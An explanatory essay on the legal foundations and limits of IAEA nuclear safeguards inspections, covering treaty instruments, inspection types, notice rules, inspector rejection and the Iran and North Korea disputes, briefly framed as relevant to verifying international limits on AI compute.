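# The legal basis and limits of international inspections, and what they imply for verifying limits on AI compute

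## What gives an international inspector the right to enter

In an international inspection, officials of an international body or another state visit a site to check whether a government is keeping a promise. The largest such system belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Its inspectors use measures called safeguards to check that states do not move nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. At 30 June 2025, the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (IAEA, 2025).

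Territorial sovereignty is the rule that a state alone exercises authority on its own soil. Foreign inspectors therefore need either the state's consent, which nearly always takes the form of a treaty, or a binding decision of the United Nations Security Council, which all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out. Negotiations over consent can fail. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and each side watched the other with its own intelligence equipment.

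AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that hold them. Every data centre stands on some state's territory, so anyone entering one to check limits on compute would need that state's consent or an order from the Security Council, as a nuclear inspector does.

### The Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreement

The IAEA's authority begins with its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, in force since 1957. Article III.A.5 allows the agency to apply safeguards to projects it assists, to any arrangement between states if the parties ask for them, and to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. Under Article XII, the agency may then examine the design of plants, require operating records, call for reports and send in inspectors. Article XII.A.6 gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose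 job involves safeguarded material or equipment. The state may send officials with the inspectors, provided this causes no delay.

The opening words of Article XII limit the powers in that passage to agency projects and to arrangements in which the parties have requested safeguards, so the passage does not create a general right of entry. Laura Rockwood, a longtime lawyer at the agency, describes the safeguards provisions as "not self-executing" in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013). A state can accept inspections without joining the IAEA, and joining does not by itself commit it to them. An IAEA (2021) brief makes the same point about membership. An inspector therefore cannot claim a right to enter under Article XII alone, because the state must separately consent to inspections.

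Most states consent to inspections because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty separates five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) from all other parties. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards under a separate agreement "to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA", as quoted in an IAEA booklet. Inspectors have no right to enter under the NPT until that agreement is in force.

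The gap can last for decades. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts four states without nuclear weapons that had no such agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Guinea and Somalia, both long-standing parties to the NPT, brought theirs into force only in 2026, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the IAEA's governing board.

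An inspector's right to enter ultimately comes from the individual safeguards agreement. Iran's, for example, was published as INFCIRC/214, in the agency's "information circular" series, and has been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, 2026). Agreements under the NPT follow a common pattern, INFCIRC/153, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). In paragraph 1, the state undertakes to accept safeguards, and paragraph 2 gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that they are applied.

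According to Rockwood, the state requests a draft of such an agreement, the IAEA's Secretariat (the staff under its Director General) prepares one from standard texts, the 35-state Board of Governors approves it, and the Director General signs it. The agreement takes effect on signature or once the state gives notice that it has met its own constitutional requirements. Even then, paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to obtain the state's consent to each inspector by name. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

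### Which instruments bind, and how each may change

Safeguards agreements come in three types, and the difference lies mainly in how much each state has put on the table.

An item-specific agreement covers only the materials, plants and equipment that it lists. States usually conclude one because a supplier makes it a condition of sale, as Fisher and Mayhew note in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, have agreements of this type. The state may not use the listed items for any military purpose, and the agreement includes the Statute's broad right of access to relevant people, places and information.

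A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. In exchange, states obtained tighter limits on how intrusive inspections could be. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" within a plant, although Rockwood stresses that this limit does not apply to ad hoc or special inspections.

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, which the NPT does not require of them. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a treaty that would put safeguards only on states without nuclear weapons. The American offer grew out of that objection, according to the U.S. State Department's introduction to the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). The state draws up a list of facilities and the IAEA picks from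 it. Coverage is thin. The agency's conclusions for 2024 for all five states rested on ten selected facilities, according to a table from Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA, 2026).

The Additional Protocol, whose model text (INFCIRC/540) the Board approved in 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. A state can adopt it only alongside a safeguards agreement, and the protocol prevails where the two conflict. A state with a comprehensive agreement that adopts the protocol must accept every measure in the model text, while nuclear-weapon states may choose among them. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement. Safeguards agreements also have subsidiary arrangements, which set out the detailed technical rules. A general part covers matters such as contact points and reporting deadlines, and an attachment for each facility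 sets how often inspectors visit and where they may go. The IAEA keeps these documents confidential.

Rockwood sets out how the parties may change each of these texts, and the Statute has its own procedure in Article XVIII.

| Instrument | Legal force | How it may change |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Treaty among the members | Two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, approve and two-thirds of all members accept; the change then binds everyone who stays |
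| Item-specific agreement | Treaty | By consent of the parties; if the Board revises the general safeguards document behind it, the state may insist on a matching amendment |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Treaty | By consent of both parties; a Board revision of INFCIRC/153 binds no state until that state accepts it |
| Voluntary-offer agreement | Treaty | The state may withdraw material or facilities by notifying the IAEA |
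| Additional Protocol | Treaty, read as one with the safeguards agreement | By consent of both parties, except for two technical annexes |
| Subsidiary arrangements | Disputed; the IAEA treats them as binding | By an exchange of letters, without a Board vote |

The annexes, which are the exception, list nuclear-related activities and equipment, and such lists go out of date. The Board may amend them on the advice of a working group of experts, and the new list takes effect for every Additional Protocol four months later. States still consent to these changes, but they do so in advance and only for a narrow technical matter.

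Iran's dispute with the IAEA raised the question of whether subsidiary arrangements are binding. In February 2003 Iran accepted a new version of Code 3.1, which requires a state to hand over the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build. The old version let the state wait until much nearer the arrival of nuclear material. In March 2007 Iran announced a return to the old version. The IAEA replied that agreed arrangements "cannot be modified unilaterally" and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them (quoted by James Acton in a 2009 Carnegie Endowment article). Acton regarded the arrangements as, in effect, contracts, while the law professor Daniel Joyner doubted that they carry legal force. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) sets out the disagreement.

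Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 favours the IAEA on the narrow point of whether a state can change its subsidiary arrangements alone, since it provides for changes "by agreement between the Agency and the State". The consequences of a breach are less clear. Board members asked how the Secretariat would classify Iran's conduct in law, and the IAEA's Legal Adviser replied in *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009). *Iran nuclear program* (Mercille, 2009) reproduces passages of that reply from the journalist Gareth Porter. In them, the Legal Adviser called the conduct inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements but found it "difficult to conclude" that it breached the safeguards agreement as such. On that view, a duty that appears only in the subsidiary arrangements is weaker than one in the agreement itself, even if the state had no right to drop it.

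### Who decides

The Secretariat does the daily work of planning inspections, requesting access and judging whether a state's information is consistent. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, but the Director General works under the authority and control of the Board. For example, the Director General sent a February 2026 report on Iran to the Board and, in parallel, to the Security Council because the Board had requested this in a resolution three months earlier (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

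The Board makes the decisions with legal and political weight, most of them by a simple majority of the members voting. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, which decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. INFCIRC/153 adds two powers. If the Board considers an action by the state "essential and urgent" for verification, it can demand that action at once, even during a formal dispute (paragraph 18). If it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can also report that to the Security Council (paragraph 19).

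The IAEA's sanctions are modest and cannot get an inspector into a building if the state refuses entry. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for supplied equipment back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

New inspection methods have raised the question of how far the Secretariat and the Board can go without asking each state. In 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals for stronger safeguards into two groups. It held that existing agreements allowed the first group, which included taking environmental samples during inspections, and the Board simply "took note" of the plan. It believed the second group needed new legal authority, and those proposals became the Additional Protocol. The Board took note again in 2002, when the Secretariat presented a scheme for tailoring inspections to individual states. Rockwood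 describes this scheme in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

The Security Council sits above the Board and can compel a state to admit inspectors without its agreement, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In an exchange with Ford in *IAEA Legal Standards*, Joyner accepts that the Council can bind a state but denies that it can give the IAEA powers beyond the agency's own Statute and agreements. In Iraq, however, the Council did give the agency additional authority, and the agency used it, according to Fisher and Mayhew. Even if Joyner is right, his objection concerns what the IAEA may do under its own constitution and would not release the state from the Council's order.

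### Three rules of treaty law

Once a state has consented, general treaty law governs the legal effect of that consent. The main statement of that law is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 1 limits the Convention to treaties between states, whereas a safeguards agreement is made with an international organisation. Article 3 closes most of this gap by preserving any rule that would apply to such agreements under general international law, independently of the Convention. States later adopted a companion text for agreements involving organisations, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), whose preamble calls the duty to keep treaties "universally recognized" (Centre for International Law copy).

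Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform the treaties that bind them in good faith. A state that has agreed to inspections therefore cannot decide afresh whether to allow each visit. The Convention lets states end or suspend a treaty on a few grounds, including impossibility of performance (Article 61) and a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62), but not because compliance is inconvenient.

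Article 27 bars a state from invoking its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. Rockwood gives the example of a private company that refuses to let inspectors into its plant. The IAEA would turn to the government, and if the government would not or could not obtain access, the state would be in breach, not the company. A government with constitutional difficulties should therefore settle them before it notifies the IAEA that the agreement can enter into force. Afterwards they are its own problem. (A narrow exception, Article 46, concerns defects in the consent itself.)

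Article 31 requires a treaty to be interpreted in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on a meaning. The longest-running argument in safeguards law is over how to apply this article. In February 1992 the Board affirmed that comprehensive agreements require the IAEA to check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. The agency has relied on that reading ever since, and its reports on Iran cite the Board's repeated confirmations, as Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) observed. Joyner, in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), called the reading revisionist. In Joyner's account, officials and states understood the agreements more narrowly for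 their first two decades, and many states remain unconvinced.

The IAEA has the better case on the wording. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 refers to "all" nuclear material in "all" peaceful activities, with no mention of whether the state has declared it. The appeal to Board practice is weaker, because the parties to a safeguards agreement are the IAEA and one state, and a vote among 35 governments does not obviously show that a state not on the Board agreed. Paragraph 2 also provides that safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and those terms restrict where inspectors may go. Rockwood, who defends the wide reading, accepts that the IAEA has only limited means of looking for undeclared material in a state without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's yearly conclusion for such states covers only declared material.

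## Inspecting declared sites

A declared site is one that the state has reported to the IAEA. The agency's rights are most detailed there, but they have limits. Inspectors need a specific provision for any access they seek, because paragraph 70 of INFCIRC/153 allows inspections only as paragraphs 71 to 82 provide, and paragraph 48 adds visits to check a plant's design.

What the inspectors want to find out determines the type of visit (paragraphs 48 and 71 to 73). The type of visit then determines which places they may enter (paragraph 76) and how much warning the state gets (paragraph 83). Paragraphs 74 and 75 list what inspectors may do once inside. If the purpose is proper but paragraph 76 doesn't give access to the place, the agency has to seek a special inspection, which requires consultation with the state.

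A formal request should cite the state's own agreement, not the IAEA's model. The matching article is usually easy to find. In Iran's agreement, for example, published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), the articles on information and inspectors have the same numbers as the model's paragraphs.

On most of these visits, inspectors check whether the state's accounts of its nuclear material are accurate. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure all nuclear material entering and leaving. It keeps accounts for each zone, reports changes to the IAEA every month, and periodically counts the material physically there. The gap between the accounts and the count is called "material unaccounted for". In its technical conclusion, the IAEA states this gap for each zone, with its margin of error (paragraph 30).

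### Ad hoc inspections

Ad hoc inspections are the first to take place under an agreement. The state must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Inspectors may then visit to verify that report and any changes since its date (paragraph 71(a) and (b)).

At this stage, paragraph 76(a) gives inspectors access to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. For example, if inspectors find records at a laboratory showing that it sent uranium to a building across town, they can visit that building too. The IAEA must give at least a week's notice. This access lasts only until the IAEA and the state have written the "strategic points" for routine inspections into the subsidiary arrangements, which they should try to bring into force within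 90 days.

The other use of ad hoc inspections, checking nuclear material that enters or leaves a state, lasts as long as the agreement. When a state plans to export more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material (a weighted unit explained below), it must notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before preparing the shipment. Imports above the same amount also require notice. With 24 hours' warning, inspectors may go to the place named in the notification to identify the material and, if possible, measure it. However, the agency may not delay the shipment or the unpacking (paragraphs 93 and 96), so inspectors who arrive late may miss the chance to check the material before it is shipped or unpacked.

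### Design information and strategic points

The IAEA has to know how a plant works before routine inspections can begin. Paragraph 43 requires the state to describe the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and its accounting procedures. The subsidiary arrangements set the deadline for submitting this information on a new plant, and Iran's dispute over Code 3.1 is about that deadline.

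The IAEA first examines the documents. It uses them to define the material balance areas, decide how often the operator should take stock, and choose where to take measurements and place cameras and seals (paragraph 46). It may then send inspectors, "in co-operation with the State", to check that the building matches the description. This check is called design information verification and requires at least a week's notice. Paragraph 48 does not limit these visits to strategic points, and such a limit would make little sense because the agency chooses those points based on the design. The state must also report any modification relevant to safeguards, and the agency may visit again to verify that information.

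Paragraph 48 covers only the design, though. The agency needs an inspection under paragraphs 71 to 73 to weigh or sample the material inside, and it often requests a design verification and an inspection together. In February 2026, after satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, the agency requested a design verification and a check of the inventory. The request appears in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board and the Security Council.

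Another site at Isfahan shows why this step matters. On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant there. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.) The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, but the agency cancelled the visit after Israel began attacking Iran the next day. Five months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's precise location or whether it held nuclear material. In February 2026 it offered to start with the documents, if necessary at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The visit had not taken place by November 2026, when the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Although the site is declared, the IAEA cannot plan routine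 inspections there because it has never examined the plant's design.

A strategic point is a location that the agency selects while examining a facility's design. Paragraph 116 of the IAEA's model agreement requires that, under normal conditions, the information from all the strategic points taken together be "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. The points may include places where material enters or leaves a process, storage areas, and places where the agency puts cameras or seals.

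That definition explains why routine access stops at these points. If they already yield all the information the agency needs, inspecting the rest of the plant adds cost and friction but no useful information. The underlying principle, in paragraph 6, is to follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments at certain points, as far as technology permits. The arrangement also suited states with commercial nuclear industries, which did not want foreign officials walking among their equipment. A state may ask for a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors account for the material entering and leaving without studying the step itself.

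The weakness is in the words "under normal conditions". The IAEA picks the points from a design that the state has supplied. An undisclosed pipe that draws off material between two points would defeat the scheme, or at least make it depend on the accounts showing a loss large enough to distinguish from measurement error. Design verification is the main protection against this, which is why the agency presses so hard for it.

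Several paragraphs require the agency to limit its intrusion. Safeguards must not hamper a state's economic and technological development or interfere unduly with its plants, and they must be consistent with prudent management practice (paragraph 4). The agency must protect commercial secrets (paragraph 5), require only the information it needs (paragraph 8), and concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that could readily yield weapons material (paragraph 6). It may verify other material less closely only if this does not hamper safeguards.

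A state can use these duties to argue for a shorter visit, a different hour or a less disruptive method of measurement. They are a poor basis for refusing a visit, because paragraph 4 governs how safeguards "shall be implemented", not whether they are. If unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, under paragraph 76(d) the state and the agency promptly work out an arrangement that still lets the agency do its job, and the Director General reports it to the Board.

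### Routine inspections

Routine inspections are the regular visits that follow. Inspectors check that the state's reports match the plant's records, verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material, and look into possible causes of any discrepancy (paragraph 72). They may access only the strategic points and the records.

The state must keep two kinds of records for at least five years. Accounting records show every change in the inventory and the measurements behind it. Operating records show how the plant calibrated its tanks and instruments, took inventory, and investigated any loss.

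At the strategic points, inspectors may make their own measurements, watch the operator take samples and obtain duplicates, test the instruments, and use surveillance equipment. Installing equipment permanently or applying seals requires prior agreement in the subsidiary arrangements. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. If they need a valve opened, they must ask the operator. State officials may accompany the inspectors, as under the Statute.

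The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, or sealed stores of such material, and a week's notice elsewhere. The notice must list the inspectors, places and dates. Paragraph 84 also lets the agency make some of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. Even then, it must take account of the operating plans the state has sent it and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods when it can expect visits.

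| Visit | Purpose | Places open | Records | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, initial report (71(a), (b)) | Verify the first declaration and later changes | Any location where the report or related inspections indicate nuclear material, until strategic points exist | Accounting and operating records | One week |
| Ad hoc, transfers (71(c)) | Identify and measure exports and imports | The location named in the state's notification | Accounting and operating records | 24 hours |
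| Design information verification (48) | Check that a plant matches its description | The facility | Design information, on the state's premises if sensitive | One week |
| Routine (72) | Check reports, records and material | Strategic points | Accounting and operating records | 24 hours for plutonium or uranium above 5%; otherwise one week |
| Routine, unannounced (84) | As for other routine inspections | Strategic points | Accounting and operating records | None |

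Inspectors who want to reweigh highly enriched uranium in a declared store can do so in a routine inspection under paragraph 72(b), with 24 hours' notice. If they learn that the operator has built a new wall across the store, they can ask for design verification under paragraph 48. But nothing in the table gives them access to a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) if it holds no nuclear material.

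Iran's centrifuge workshops are an example of this gap. Under a joint statement of March 2023, Iran let the IAEA install cameras in workshops at Isfahan "on a voluntary basis", but withheld the recordings. That September, the IAEA proposed a limited check of the stored data and reported that Iran called the proposal "not acceptable". The IAEA had described the check as voluntary and did not claim a right to it under the safeguards agreement.

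When inspectors can't get in, the notice period is rarely the reason. In September 2025 the IAEA notified Iran of visits to eleven facilities in Tehran and Isfahan that had escaped the June attacks. At first Iran let inspectors into only one, a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA complained that Iran had withheld access even where the agency had given 14 days' notice, twice the longest period in paragraph 83.

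Delay also makes it harder to detect diversion in time. The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more) within a month, so it has to verify stocks of it about once a month. By November 2025 it had not verified Iran's stock for five months. A year later, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

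### The ceiling on routine inspection

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much routine inspecting the agency may do. The unit is the man-day, or inspector-day, which is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. A two-hour visit therefore counts as a whole inspector-day, and a team of five uses five inspector-days each day. A "man-year" is 300 inspector-days.

The amount of inspection allowed depends on how much nuclear material a plant holds and how close that material is to weapons use. The effective kilogram is a unit that combines the two. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, with the enrichment written as a decimal (0.20 for 20%). In the formulas below, E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

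| Facility | Yearly ceiling on routine inspection |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of a man-year, or 50 inspector-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years, or 450 inspector-days |
| All other facilities | One-third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E, or 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

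A fuel plant that holds 10,000 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, and processes no more than that in a year, has 10,000 × 0.20² = 400 effective kilograms. Because the plant is neither a reactor nor a sealed store, its ceiling is 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year, which is above the 450-day minimum. That would allow two inspectors to be in the plant on 300 days of the year.

The weight must be that of the uranium alone, not the compound containing it. Another easy mistake is to use only the weight of the uranium-235, here 2,000 kg, when the squared enrichment already accounts for the uranium-235 share.

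At a lower enrichment of 4%, the same 10,000 kg comes to 16 effective kilograms and moves to the last row of the table, where the ceiling is about 106 inspector-days. The model uses a fixed multiplier of 0.0001 for natural uranium, so 10,000 kg of it comes to one effective kilogram, and the agency may make one routine inspection a year. Under the square-root formula, doubling the enrichment doubles the result, but doubling the weight raises it by about 40%.

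The 450-day minimum matters for small stocks of very sensitive material. Just before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. If a single processing plant held all of it, the plant would have about 159 effective kilograms. The formula alone would give 378 inspector-days, so the minimum would raise the ceiling to 450.

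These figures are upper limits, and paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep the number, intensity and length of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. In deciding how much to inspect within those limits, the agency must consider the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, and how easily the plant's layout lets inspectors verify the flow of material (paragraph 81). A state may ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating inspections too heavily on particular plants.

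Inspection effort can also rise when a plant changes its operations. In December 2024, Iran sharply increased its production of 60% enriched uranium at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. The IAEA (2025) reports that it asked for more frequent and more intensive safeguards measures there, and that Iran agreed.

### Choosing and rejecting inspectors

Even with a valid purpose, an open location and proper notice, inspectors can visit only if the state has accepted them. Under paragraph 85, the Director General sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the candidate. If it does, the Director General may designate that person as an inspector for the state, which must then issue any visa needed "as quickly as possible" (paragraph 86).

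Paragraph 9 lets a state object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any later time, even after accepting the inspector. It does not require a reason or limit the number of objections. After each objection, the agency must propose someone else. The only check is possible referral to the Board.

Iran used this power on 16 September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. It had removed another shortly before. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, issued the same day, Grossi (2023) called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. Those removed were among the agency's leading enrichment experts and made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran.

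Iran's foreign ministry presented the exclusion of inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in October that the inspectors came from three European countries with a record of "harsh political behaviors".

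The text allowed Iran to withdraw the inspectors, so the IAEA could object only to how Iran had used that right. In its November 2023 report, the agency argued that removing inspectors because of what their governments had said subjected its technical work to politics between states. It also argued that the withdrawal was contrary to the cooperation required by the safeguards agreement and to the "spirit of collaboration" promised in the March joint statement. In a letter of 31 October, Grossi added that the withdrawal risked impeding inspections within the meaning of Article 9(a)(iii) of Iran's agreement, the clause that allows referral to the Board.

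Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights and that the alleged risk to inspections "lacks any legal basis". In December 2023 he said that Iran had accepted 120 inspectors, according to Iran International.

The figure of 120 does not answer the complaint, which was about expertise in enrichment, not the number of inspectors. The objection to nationality is also less simple than the IAEA made it sound. The model agreement requires the Director General to state each candidate's nationality, so its drafters must have expected states to take it into account. It is more troubling that Iran had already accepted these inspectors and later removed them because of their governments' conduct. A state that may do this freely can punish other governments for criticizing it at the Board by weakening the inspections the Board relies on.

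The IAEA had an arguable but not strong case under Article 9(a)(iii) in 2023. The clause requires "repeated refusal", and it is doubtful that a single batch of withdrawals following one earlier removal qualifies. The clause also requires that inspections "would be impeded". The agency reported a direct and serious effect on its work at the enrichment plants but did not identify an inspection it had been unable to carry out.

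The Board took no action at its November 2023 meeting, as Davenport (2023) noted in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, but on 5 June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. According to the IAEA, Eslami wrote the next day that Iran's position was unchanged and "will remain as it is". In November 2024, Iran agreed to consider four other experienced inspectors. The agency proposed them on 12 December, and Iran turned them down four days later, saying that events before the Board's November session had compromised the two sides' joint efforts.

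After that second round, "repeated refusal" described Iran's conduct much better. Yet Iran agreed in the same month to closer safeguards at Fordow, which supported its claim that inspections could continue without the inspectors it had rejected. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The Board did not settle how many inspectors a state may refuse before it breaches Article 9.

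## Reaching undeclared sites through special inspections

Routine and ad hoc inspections take inspectors to places that the state has reported or that its reports lead to. If the IAEA suspects that there is nuclear material elsewhere, its main tool under a comprehensive safeguards agreement is the special inspection. States with an Additional Protocol have also accepted an easier way for inspectors to reach such places.

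### Two grounds and one procedure

Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 gives two grounds for a special inspection. Under 73(a), the agency may inspect to verify a "special report", which a state must send without delay if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if an unexpected change at a plant has made unauthorised removal possible. Under 73(b), the agency may inspect if it considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities".

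The ground for a special inspection in 73(b) is broad. The agency judges whether it is met and does not have to show that anyone has diverted material. Discrepancies in the accounts can be enough.

An inspection counts as special if it exceeds the limit on routine inspection, if it involves access to information or places beyond what paragraph 76 allows, or both. A special inspection can therefore take place at a declared plant. Inspectors may use the same methods as on any other inspection, including taking measurements and samples.

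Under the procedure in paragraph 77, the state and the agency must consult "forthwith". The agency may then make extra inspections at places already open to it, and the text does not require the state's agreement. But it may obtain access to new places or information only "in agreement with the State".

This wording does not give the state a veto. If the two sides disagree about whether the agency needs the access, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can take it to binding arbitration. The Board can also demand that the state act at once if it judges the action "essential and urgent". Such a demand is the only quick route, because the IAEA's model agreement sets no deadline for the consultations or an arbitral ruling.

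### What Iraq's hidden programme changed

For two decades the agency hardly used this power. It judged each facility separately, as Rockwood explains in her article for the Arms Control Association. Inspectors checked that declared facilities, especially research reactors, were not making undeclared material, but they did not look for such material elsewhere in the country.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running secret programmes to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. Some of the secret facilities stood on the same sites as declared ones, according to Fisher and Mayhew. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991 and again in September.

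Material accounting could not have exposed a programme like this. If a state reports 100 kg of uranium and inspectors count 100 kg, the accounts balance even if there is a second, undeclared plant next door. The rule confining routine inspections to strategic points also kept inspectors out of the building next door. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, later compared the old practice to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because "it's easier to look here".

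The Board responded with a series of decisions. In September 1991 it asked Blix to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory under that country's new agreement. In February 1992, while discussing special inspections, it made its decision on completeness, which it presented as reaffirming a right that existing agreements already contained. The Board recorded this decision in a summary by its chairman, without a vote, and some states have since argued that such a summary is not a formal decision. Rockwood replies that the Board used the same form for its second finding against Iraq, which nobody treats as informal.

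### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. It sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May, and ad hoc inspections began the same month. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) covers the dispute that followed and reprints the letters between the two sides.

North Korea's initial report listed a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. It was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, when it extracted a small quantity of plutonium from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods. It let inspectors sample the plutonium and the waste.

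Reprocessing splits a batch of fuel into plutonium and waste, and traces of plutonium stay in the waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. By July 1992 the agency had found that North Korea's did not. In a briefing to members of the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) published, Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but the agency could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

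North Korea accepted the new sampling voluntarily, but it may not have expected the samples to reveal so much. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded for the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official says that "they didn't know how powerful it was". Former officials also recall that the agency's technical abilities had just improved greatly because of Iraq.

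The agency now needed to find the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A third party had given the agency information about places at Yongbyon that might hold such waste. In September 1992 North Korea let officials briefly visit two places. The officials ruled out one, and at the other they saw what looked like a one-storey building, under military control, with military equipment inside.

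Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later showed that it had a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a different site at Yongbyon, laid out much like a waste store the agency knew near Baghdad. In the autumn of 1992, someone had covered the Yongbyon site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

Blix tried at first to avoid a formal special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. North Korea had earlier invited IAEA officials to see any site, declared or not. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, Blix relied on that invitation to ask the minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, for access to both sites. The North Koreans replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". In January they declined the visits, saying that the sites were military and that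 the agency had relied on information from a third party.

On 9 February 1993 Blix made a formal request under Article 73(b) of North Korea's agreement. He listed the main inconsistencies, asked for historical and waste disposal records, named the two sites and said inspectors had to take samples there. On 20 February Choi brought a delegation to Vienna that supplied some data on the reactor but offered no access.

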